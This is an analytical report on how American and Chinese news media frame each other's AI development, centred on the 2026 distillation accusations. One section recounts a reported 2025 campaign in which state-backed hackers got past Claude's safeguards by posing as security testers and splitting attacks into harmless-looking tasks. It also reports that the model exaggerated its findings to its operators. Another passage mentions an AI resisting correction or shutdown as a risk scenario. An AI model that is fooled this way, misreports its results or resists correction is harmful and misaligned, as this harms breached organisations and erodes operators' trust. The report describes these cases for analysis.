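# How US and Chinese news media portray each other's AI development

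## Frames, mirror images and the two press systems

News organisations in the United States and China regularly report on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) in the other country, the chips it runs on and the measures the two governments take against each other. Much of this reporting treats AI as part of the governments' rivalry in trade, technology and military power. Researchers who study the coverage draw on the work of media scholars, who look at which facts journalists select and whom they blame, and of psychologists of conflict, who look at whether two hostile countries come to hold the same picture of each other with the roles swapped.

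Both fields could study an exchange from September 2026. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from American systems since at least late 2024 and used them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies said that Chinese companies got around the American firms' geographic restrictions through a grey market of proxies and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also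 said that the Chinese government was probably aware of what the six were doing.

The next day's headlines emphasized opposite sides of the dispute. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, led with the accusation on the American technology site Engadget, and the full headline ended with "to copy American models". Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, led with the rebuttal in the Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily. Both headlines are accurate, but the first presents Chinese companies as caught in wrongdoing by American officials, while the second presents China as responding to claims from Washington.

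### What a frame is

Media scholars call this kind of difference a difference of frame. In *Framing*, the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) gives the usual definition: to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of an issue. "Salient" means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Frames can serve four functions: defining a problem, naming its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, judged this to be atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. A single sentence can serve several of these functions, though many serve none, and a frame need not include all four.

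The September exchange has all four on both sides.

| Function | American agencies | Global Times reporters and their sources |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Chinese firms extract restricted capabilities and threaten US technological leadership | Washington turns a normal commercial practice into a security issue and spreads mistrust |
| Cause | A development strategy with distillation at its core | American anxiety about a shrinking lead, and a wish to monopolise computing power |
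| Judgement | "Aggressive, malicious" conduct | "Hegemonic bullying" and a double standard |
| Remedy | US firms should put defences in place | Countries should rebuild trust and cooperate; China will retaliate if the US acts |

The two sides agree on more than the table suggests. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique. They object to the scale and intent of the companies' distillation and to how the companies got access. China's commerce ministry defends the technique itself, and *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, relays its argument that distillation is neutral and common and that American firms do it too. The story doesn't mention proxies, shared subscriptions or terms of use, so someone who read only that story would get a fair idea of what distillation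 is but wouldn't learn what the Americans had objected to.

Entman considered this kind of omission as important as selection, and he used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show why. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 percent chose A. The experimenters then described the same options in terms of deaths, leaving out the lives saved. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although it is the same programme as A.

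Entman argued that a frame affects readers through what they already believe, so finding one in a newspaper does not prove that it influenced anybody. He also thought that journalists could follow all the rules of objective reporting and still pass on one side's frame, because a few scattered facts from the other side do not amount to a rival account of the problem. Chen and Li's story, for example, lists the advisory's main charges and reports the agencies' concession that distillation is legitimate, but it presents the concession as a sign that the accusation makes no sense.

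### The mirror image

In the table, each country's media portray the other country as the aggressor and their own as protecting itself. The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner described this pattern in US-Soviet relations in a 1961 article and called it the "mirror image". *Two worlds, Urie Bronfenbrenner* (Tudge, 2016) describes Bronfenbrenner's papers on the subject as being about how Americans and Russians see each other.

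Bronfenbrenner grew up speaking Russian at home and, according to Time magazine's review of his later book on child-rearing in the two countries, made nine visits to the Soviet Union from 1960 onwards. Some of what he learned there came from guarded private conversations. In an interview published by the child-development society SRCD, he recalled a walk in Moscow's Gorky Park with another scientist, who praised him for reading between the lines and then asked when he would learn to talk between them. A visitor who can follow such conversations is well placed to notice what people believe about the other country, but less able to judge how many of them believe it. A mirror image that one observer draws from conversations is therefore only a hypothesis about a population.

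Later psychologists listed the traits in the two images. According to the research service GSDRC's summary of Herbert Kelman's work on international conflict, each side sees itself as virtuous, peaceful, willing to compromise and arming only for defence, and sees the other as evil, hostile, responsive only to force and arming for attack. An American would therefore see American missiles as defensive and Soviet missiles as a threat, while a Soviet citizen would believe the reverse.

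Such beliefs are hard to shift, and Kelman's account gives several reasons:

- People notice and remember what fits the image they already have, and they adjust or discount what does not, so as to keep their beliefs consistent.
- They explain the same act differently depending on who did it. A hostile act by the enemy shows its character, while a friendly one is a tactic or a response to pressure. If a Chinese company gives a model away, an American who distrusts China can read the gift as an attempt to undercut American firms.
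- They act on the image and so produce the behaviour they expected. Suppose American companies shut out Chinese users because they expect theft. Some Chinese developers then come in through proxies, which American officials take as proof of bad faith and a reason for tighter restrictions, and Chinese officials take the tighter restrictions as proof that Washington wants to hold China down.

Kelman adds that once the image is part of a national consensus, people come to think that even believing the enemy has changed is dangerous.

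The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *National Images and International Systems* that a nation's image of another determines its behaviour, whether or not the image is true. He had in mind Lewis Fry Richardson's mathematical models of arms races, in which each nation reacts to the other's hostility. Boulding argued that a nation reacts to the hostility it perceives. The news media help shape that perception, since few people in the United States or China have much other knowledge of the other country's government or its AI laboratories. *If an enemy did not exist*, an essay in the Palestine-Israel Journal, argues that leaders create the enemy image, that newspapers and television sustain it, and that it flourishes where the two peoples have little contact.

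But these images fade. *Enemy Images*, a teaching manual from Psychologists for Social Responsibility, first appeared in 1989 and was about the Soviet Union. Its second edition cites a 2003 Gallup poll in which 75 percent of respondents said they did not consider Russia's government evil.

A good objection to all this is that two accusations can have the same form without being equally true. Nothing in the psychology supports concluding from a mirror image that both sides are exaggerating by about the same amount. The policy analyst Charles Baroch gave a similar warning during the cold war, which one can accept while rejecting his politics. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that American policy had swung between unrealistic pictures of the Soviet Union, including the 1960s "myth" that the two systems were converging.

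The American and Chinese accusations about distillation need to be checked separately, because they may not be equivalent. The Chinese ministry's charge of a double standard rests on the claim that American firms have distilled Chinese models. But the ministry also says that China's open-source models are open to companies everywhere, including American ones. Distilling an openly released model doesn't evade any restrictions on access, whereas using proxies to reach a service closed to the user does. The two factual claims could therefore both be true without describing equivalent conduct. The American accusation is also hard to verify independently. Chen and Li write that the advisory contained no evidence. The agencies do give names, volumes and methods, but the logs that could confirm them belong to the American companies. The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is a still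 weaker claim, because it is a judgement about what officials in Beijing knew.

### Indexing: why journalists follow officials

Both September stories began with officials. The best-known explanation of this habit in the American press is the indexing hypothesis, which the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*. It holds that journalists tend to "index" the range of voices and viewpoints in news and editorials to the range of views in mainstream government debate. The news has two sides when powerful officials disagree, but when they agree, critics from outside government mostly drop out or appear in stories about protests and lawbreaking that put them in a bad light. Bennett tested the idea on four years of New York Times coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

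The indexing hypothesis does not require censorship or even conscious bias. Indexing is a rule of thumb that an editor can defend to an owner or an angry reader, and journalists can think of it as respect for elected government. Bennett gives the example of NBC, which reported boldly on El Salvador while Congress was arguing over human rights there. After the country's 1984 election brought in a president whom both parties in Congress could accept, the network virtually dropped the story, although many of the conditions it had covered were unchanged. When Bennett raised this with the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

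Bennett expected the range of voices in the news to vary by subject and thought it might be narrower in foreign affairs than in, say, civil liberties. His theory fairly clearly predicts that the more officials in Washington agree that China is a rival to beat, the less room American news about AI will give to people who reject that premise. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups, which have a commercial stake in the matter, urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. It would be evidence of indexing if leading American outlets included these startups in stories about distillation only after a senator or cabinet member took their side.

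*China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026), a story on an industrial-security trade site, takes most of its opening from the agencies' advisory, in places word for word. Its first sentence credits the agencies, but its second states without attribution that distillation campaigns form the core of the Chinese companies and their strategy. The agencies had said only that the campaigns form the core of the strategy. Within a day, the story had presented an official claim as fact and slightly broadened it. Such close copying doesn't test Bennett's hypothesis, which concerns the leading outlets that set the news agenda. He expected small outlets to deviate, and a small site may copy an advisory simply because it is quick.

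*Unamerican Views* (2017), an article in the journal *Westminster Papers in Communication and Culture*, argues from an international comparison that the indexing hypothesis does not carry over well outside the United States. China is a hard case for it in any event, because Bennett was explaining why journalists who are free to look beyond the government so often don't. Chinese journalists work under party supervision, including directives on what to publish, so we can infer little about a reporter's habits from a story that keeps to the ministry's line. Coverage in the two countries can look alike, but the difference shows when officials contradict one another in public, which American politicians do constantly and Chinese ministries seldom do.

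### The outlets

American coverage of Chinese AI comes from several kinds of outlet. National newspapers such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal have China and technology correspondents, and their investigations often shape how other outlets cover the subject. Wire services, chiefly the Associated Press and Reuters (which is based in London but supplies much of the American press), sell short factual reports that hundreds of other outlets reprint. Broadcasters such as NBC, CNN and Fox News reach people who don't read newspapers or wire reports. The technology press ranges from consumer sites like Engadget to trade publications with a few thousand specialist readers, and its reporters tend to treat Chinese models primarily as products and only secondarily as a matter of state. Partisan sites such as Breitbart add commentary and friendly interviews with politicians.

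China's official media belong to the party or the state. People's Daily is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, Xinhua is the state news agency, CCTV is the state broadcaster, and the Global Times is the most combative of the well-known titles. Commercial media get most of their income from readers or advertising, though the state supervises them too. They include Caixin, a business magazine known for investigative work, and 36Kr, a site about startups and technology. Their readers are often investors, engineers and managers, who care more about how good an American model is and what it costs than about a ministry's opinion of it.

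Another group of Chinese outlets writes in English for foreigners. China Daily is the oldest of the English-language newspapers, and Xinhua, the Global Times and CCTV's international arm CGTN all run English services. The intended audience is evident from their websites. Xinhua's English page links to its accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which the Chinese government blocks at home, and China Daily offers a "Global Edition" separate from its "China Edition" and its Chinese-language site. Every Chinese story about the September advisory described here comes from this group.

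So these stories are good evidence of what Chinese state organisations want foreigners to read, but much weaker evidence of what audiences in China see. Domestic audiences get their news in Chinese, from television, newspapers, commercial sites and social media, and that coverage may well differ. Writers addressing foreigners have reason to stress China's openness and willingness to talk, while those writing for domestic readers can dwell on self-reliance or on practical problems that officials would rather not advertise abroad. Quotations from the English-language Global Times, which Western journalists can easily find, can therefore give a misleading idea of Chinese media as a whole.

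The English services also rely on a few official statements. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) and Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) both open with the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning. The Global Times story takes the accusation from Reuters, so readers of a Chinese party newspaper saw the US agencies' own phrase, "aggressive, malicious and targeted". Mao replied in general terms and said she had not read the specific reports.

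### Race, cooperation and shared risk

Three frames matter most for what follows. Race framing presents AI development as a contest between countries that one will win and the other lose. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a clear example at a Breitbart event in September 2026, when he said "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Chen and Li quote the remark as a symptom of American anxiety, so a story can include race language without its reporters endorsing it. They also compare which country is ahead, reporting that Chinese language models had drawn more weekly use than American ones for 19 consecutive weeks on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, and that four of the five most popular were Chinese. That ranking covers only traffic through OpenRouter.

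Cooperation framing presents talks, agreements or joint research between the countries as a possible or desirable response to AI. For example, near the end of Xinhua's story, the commerce ministry's spokesperson recalls that the two heads of state "have agreed to hold an inter-governmental dialogue on AI". The next sentences contain an offer of constructive discussion, followed by a threat of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese firms. An appeal for cooperation can be part of an accusation, because it portrays the other side as refusing to talk.

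The remaining frame depends on the idea of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control over events. This could happen through misuse, for example if a small group used a model to help make a pathogen and started a pandemic. It could also happen by accident, if an automated system in a military command misread a signal and set off a war. Or an AI system could pursue a goal its makers never meant to give it and prevent them from correcting it or switching it off. The definition doesn't depend on how likely these outcomes are, which is disputed. It excludes the more ordinary harms that fill much AI coverage, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and stolen trade secrets, as well as the prospect of one country falling behind the other.

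Shared-risk framing presents severe AI danger as a threat to both countries, whoever builds the system. A sentence in this frame might read, "An AI that escapes its developers' control would endanger Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country had built it." The final clause is essential to the frame. According to Chen and Li, the American agencies warned that distillation could strengthen Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies. That danger is grave, but it comes from the rival, so the warning fits race framing. Mao Ning's call for AI that serves "the well-being of all humanity" includes both countries but mentions no danger.

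Some passages are hard to classify. Late in their story, Chen and Li cite experts who fear that political tension will restrict exchanges on safety testing and so weaken the evaluation of AI systems everywhere. As support, they cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. This passage comes close to shared-risk framing because poor safety testing is a problem that countries could share. But the experts name no catastrophe, and Chen and Li blame American protectionism.

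## How American outlets portray Chinese AI

Many American stories about Chinese AI begin with a claim about a Chinese developer from a federal agency, a congressional committee, a think tank or an American AI company. The reporter then seeks a reply from Beijing and may also call an outside expert. Five portrayals recur in the coverage: China is catching up, Chinese companies copy, the Chinese state uses AI for surveillance and censorship, China threatens American security, and Chinese developers supply cheap models that American businesses like. One article can contain three or four of these.

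### Who supplies the story

By the time three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, the accusation had been passing between companies, officials and reporters for almost seven months:

- On 12 February OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China complaining of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. Bloomberg reviewed the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried its story.
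- The next day came FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank.
- On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in a blog post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).
- In April the White House science office made the charge in a memo, which led to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Two House committees cited the memo a few days later in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which opened an inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models.
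- On 20 November the two chairmen published their findings in a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), and listed the agencies' September advisory among the research they had drawn on.

Anthropic wrote of "industrial-scale campaigns" in February. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* quotes the same phrase from the White House memo, and the agencies used it in the title of their advisory. Officials may have their own evidence. But someone who follows these stories as they appear could count five independent sources when there are only two or three, because the American companies hold the logs.

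Officials cite the press in turn. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the homeland security committee, told CNBC that "recent reporting" on the cyber abilities of a Chinese model was "highly alarming", in remarks excerpted by the technology site Slashdot. Committees are also good sources for reporters short of time, because they provide documents, quotations and a conflict. When CNBC reported that summer on the chairmen's letter to the delivery company DoorDash, it said it had obtained the letter, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026). The committee also publicized the letter itself. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), its announcement of 31 July, quotes the letter at length.

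American AI companies are the most awkward of these sources, because they know things about their Chinese rivals that nobody else does but also compete with them. Anthropic, for example, openly supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Some people conclude that the restrictions don't work, because Chinese models have improved quickly anyway. Anthropic replies that the improvement depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, a practice called distillation. It says that doing this at scale requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for restrictions. This could well be true, but almost any news from China could be used to support the same policy, since slow progress would suggest that the restrictions work and fast progress would suggest that Chinese companies are stealing and that Washington should tighten them.

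A reporter can mention an accuser's policy goals in a single clause. The opening sentence of Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) gives the accusation and adds that Anthropic was "also making a case for export controls on chips".

The companies' interests are also mixed. In a 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In July 2026, it joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others in an open letter about open-source AI. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asked Fortune's readers whether the companies meant it.

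### What reporters can check

Reporters can learn a lot about Chinese AI without entering China. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, so a newspaper can test one or ask an engineer to. Usage rankings and military tenders are public. Sometimes outsiders uncover the information. According to the Indian news agency IANS in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding platform, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

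It is much harder to learn from outside how a Chinese laboratory trained a model, who gave an order or what an official knew. To find out, reporters need sources who will talk, and American newspapers have fewer reporters in China to find them than they once did. In March 2020 the Chinese government expelled American journalists working for the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, after the Trump administration had capped the number of Chinese staff at state outlets in the United States. A correspondent who depends on a visa also risks losing it. AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026), which covered Beijing's answer to the American agencies in September 2026, was datelined Bangkok. One dateline is little evidence of how a news agency is staffed, but it does show that a reporter can cover an official Chinese reply from another country,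 which isn't possible with an engineer's doubts about a training run.

Language further limits which Chinese sources English-speaking reporters use. Official statements reach them quickly, through state outlets or translators such as those at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). On 27 July 2026, the day China's Ministry of Commerce issued a statement on distillation, CSET published a full translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). CSET's introduction says the ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The translated text is slightly more careful, which a reporter who read only the introduction would miss. The spokesperson calls the accusation baseless and without evidence, but never states outright that no Chinese company did it.

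### Catching up

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), published two days later, opens with Silicon Valley facing a "terrifying possibility" that building the smartest models may no longer be enough to win. "Insurgency" here refers to companies publishing software that anyone may download. The story portrays Chinese AI as both catching up and cheaper, since its evidence that China is catching up is that American developers were already moving to cheaper Chinese models.

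Several kinds of evidence suggest that Chinese AI is catching up, and they measure different things. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" in capabilities and adoption. A March 2026 Reuters story, *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership*, relied on usage rankings in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The commission describes a feedback loop in which low prices and published weights attract users, and wide use helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users.

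The claim that "China is catching up" can be true of test scores without being true of profits, and usage is a poor guide to who is ahead commercially. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, but both told the House committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, IANS reports. A ranking by revenue would leave out their use. A ranking by downloads would count a student's experiment the same as a model that answers customers all day. Stanford's researchers say it is uncertain whether the developers' business strategies are viable in the long term, and the House chairmen write that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses.

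American outlets also portray the two countries as pursuing the same goal. For example, Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, wrote in the Washington Times that AI was "the defining competition of our time" and that America must win it (Babin, 2026). But in April Kyle Chan told the House China committee, at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. He said they were not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Brookings Institution published his testimony as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026).

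If Chan is right, Chinese officials could "lose" the race to AGI and still get most of what they want. American reporters who judge China only by how far it is behind the best American model would then miss those officials' main effort. Chan's claim is only about policymakers, though. The founders of Chinese AI companies may have other ambitions, and one of their companies might build AGI even if the government hasn't made that a goal.

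### Copying: the distillation accusations

The agencies' advisory of September 2026 accused six companies by name and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026) names companies, while Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) attributes the theft to China. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* also names the country, although its reporter, Derek Johnson, describes a practice that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage but do not direct. Space may explain some of this, since "China" is shorter than six company names. Even so, someone who read only headlines would think the agencies had made a stronger claim about the Chinese state than they did.

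The wording also grew stronger as others repeated the companies' accusations. Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI's February memo accused DeepSeek of free-riding. A day later, FDD used the word "stole" in the title of its brief. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions. In Fortune, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described this as an allegation that the companies had "violated corporate law", even though the article was fairly unfriendly to Anthropic.

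Reporters also had trouble explaining distillation. Defense One described simpler AI models that query more advanced ones. A Reuters story in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, described a strong model that judges the quality of a newer model's answers. Grading is only one form of distillation. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek also used Claude to produce training examples, by asking it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. In other prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades as the reward when training a new model.

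Anthropic's post contains the most detailed public evidence from any American company. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the three laboratories reached the model through proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic separated the two by looking for huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill. It attributed the campaigns to the laboratories using internet addresses, request metadata, signs in the accounts' infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users.

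| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% |

DeepSeek has been by far the best known of the three since its January 2025 release. It accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, but both Anthropic and Fortune listed it first.

I would separate two questions here that much of the coverage runs together.

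There is fairly good evidence that some Chinese companies distilled American models, but the public evidence on how much of their progress they owe to it is weak. The claim in Just Security, a law and policy journal, is only that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that the progress is owed "in significant part" to distillation. The House chairmen go further still, finding that "much of" the apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Counting exchanges with American models cannot show which claim is right. Someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the results, and only the Chinese laboratories are in a position to try.

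The Chinese replies came mostly from the government. The embassy in Washington called the White House's April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July the Ministry of Commerce argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that some were already world-leading. It also said that, "as we understand it", American companies distil Chinese models too, but it named none.

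A short gap between releases isn't strong evidence against distillation. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a short gap allows time for some distillation, though this claim also comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation.

Some American reporters also challenged the accusers over their own alleged copying. Lichtenberg set Anthropic's complaint beside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries to train its models, and quoted a Reddit user's comment, "How the turn tables". CyberScoop also mentioned the copyright suits against American laboratories. This context is useful, but it doesn't show that the companies' accusations are false. Even this sceptical coverage was largely a debate among Americans, since neither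 article quotes any of the accused Chinese companies.

### Surveillance and censorship

American AI companies also supply much of the evidence for this portrayal. In February 2025 OpenAI said that it had found a Chinese security operation building an AI tool to gather reports on anti-Chinese posts on Western social media. The New York Times mentioned this in a November 2025 story, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). In its distillation post, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's prompts had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic inferred that the purpose was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

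Reporters can check censorship more easily than most claims about Chinese AI, because they can ask a model political questions and print its answers. It is less clear how much censorship matters for the ways American companies use these models. Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and presumably few of them involve Chinese politics.

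The risk of surveillance depends on where the model runs. The House committees accepted that running a Chinese model on servers in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, IANS reports. The committees' chairmen also worry that a model carries its developers' priorities and assumptions into whatever it does, in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible but difficult to test, because an evaluation that finds nothing could always have missed something.

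### Military and cyber threat: the 2025 hacking report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic said in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

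The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

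This account is quite specific about how the attack worked, but Anthropic published almost nothing about who was behind it. The New York Times reported that the company had not disclosed who the targets were or how it identified the hackers, whom it had assessed "with high confidence" to be state-sponsored. The Times also wrote that Anthropic had not disclosed how it became aware of the attack. The company said only that the sustained activity had eventually triggered detection.

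Headlines presented China's link to the hacking campaign with different degrees of certainty. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* (2025) states the link as fact. AP's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* (2025) attributes the claim to Anthropic. The Star's headline includes "Anthropic says" but ends with "a claim refuted by China", which errs in the other direction, because "refuted" means disproved and the Chinese government had only rejected the claim.

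*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records the exchange behind that rejection. A Bloomberg reporter asked about an espionage campaign "against" Anthropic, although the hackers had used Anthropic's product against other organisations. Lin replied that he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking. The Times quoted him briefly. American stories often present the Chinese side this way, through a general answer to a passing question from an official who says he is unfamiliar with the details. Reporters can hardly be blamed when the ministry offers nothing better, and printing the answer is still fairer than leaving it out.

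Anthropic also reported that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, and warned that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale. The emphasis on Chinese hackers can obscure this danger, which doesn't depend on the attackers' nationality. The Times gave some of this context, quoting an Australian analyst on the shift towards automation and noting that the same tools help defenders. It also disclosed that it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

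The military evidence in the House report comes partly from Chinese procurement records. According to IANS, a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek's model, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. These documents are good evidence of what the army wants but weaker evidence about the developers, since an army can download an open-weight model without asking the developer.

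Similar caution applies to the chairmen's warning about South Korea, where several banks and other financial institutions were breached in September and October 2026. The chairmen write that, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made penetration-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The tool's origin doesn't identify the attacker, just as the use of Claude didn't make the 2025 campaign American.

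### Cheap and useful supplier: the House chairmen's report

This coverage portrays businesses as customers of Chinese AI, and the House inquiry collected unusually good detail about them. IANS led its account with Airbnb, where Chinese models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had evaluated or downloaded models from at least six Chinese developers. It had also deployed 25 model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. That is a low threshold for a company of its size, so some of the 25 may have had fairly minor uses.

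The two chairmen, Garbarino and John Moolenaar of the China committee, have described these purchases in different tones. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), published in April, referred to "Chinese Communist AI models". In their July letter to DoorDash, they recognised that companies choose such models for competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. The press release for the final report was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report's list of findings is more sober. It attributes adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. It also states that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands, which is as much a criticism of American companies as of Chinese ones.

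Some evidence supports calling this a strategy of dependence. The chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen add that state funds and subsidised computing help developers sell at a loss, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

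The chairmen's main analogy is Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread among rural American carriers until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A Chinese AI developer has less power to cut off existing users than the comparison suggests, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. The chairmen make a fair point that nobody can find every copy of a model that other companies have adapted, renamed and built into their products.

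Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, left out both DoorDash's estimate and the committees' concession about American servers. She covered the report on the day it was released for The Record, a news site owned by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future. She relayed a warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, however, the chairmen use those figures for the general pattern that Huawei illustrates, and say that replacing AI models can take months. None of the three American companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Her only outside expert, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, agreed with the report and described China as using state policy and capital to kill competition. Smalley did explain that companies choose these models because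 they are cheap, easy to customise and effective.

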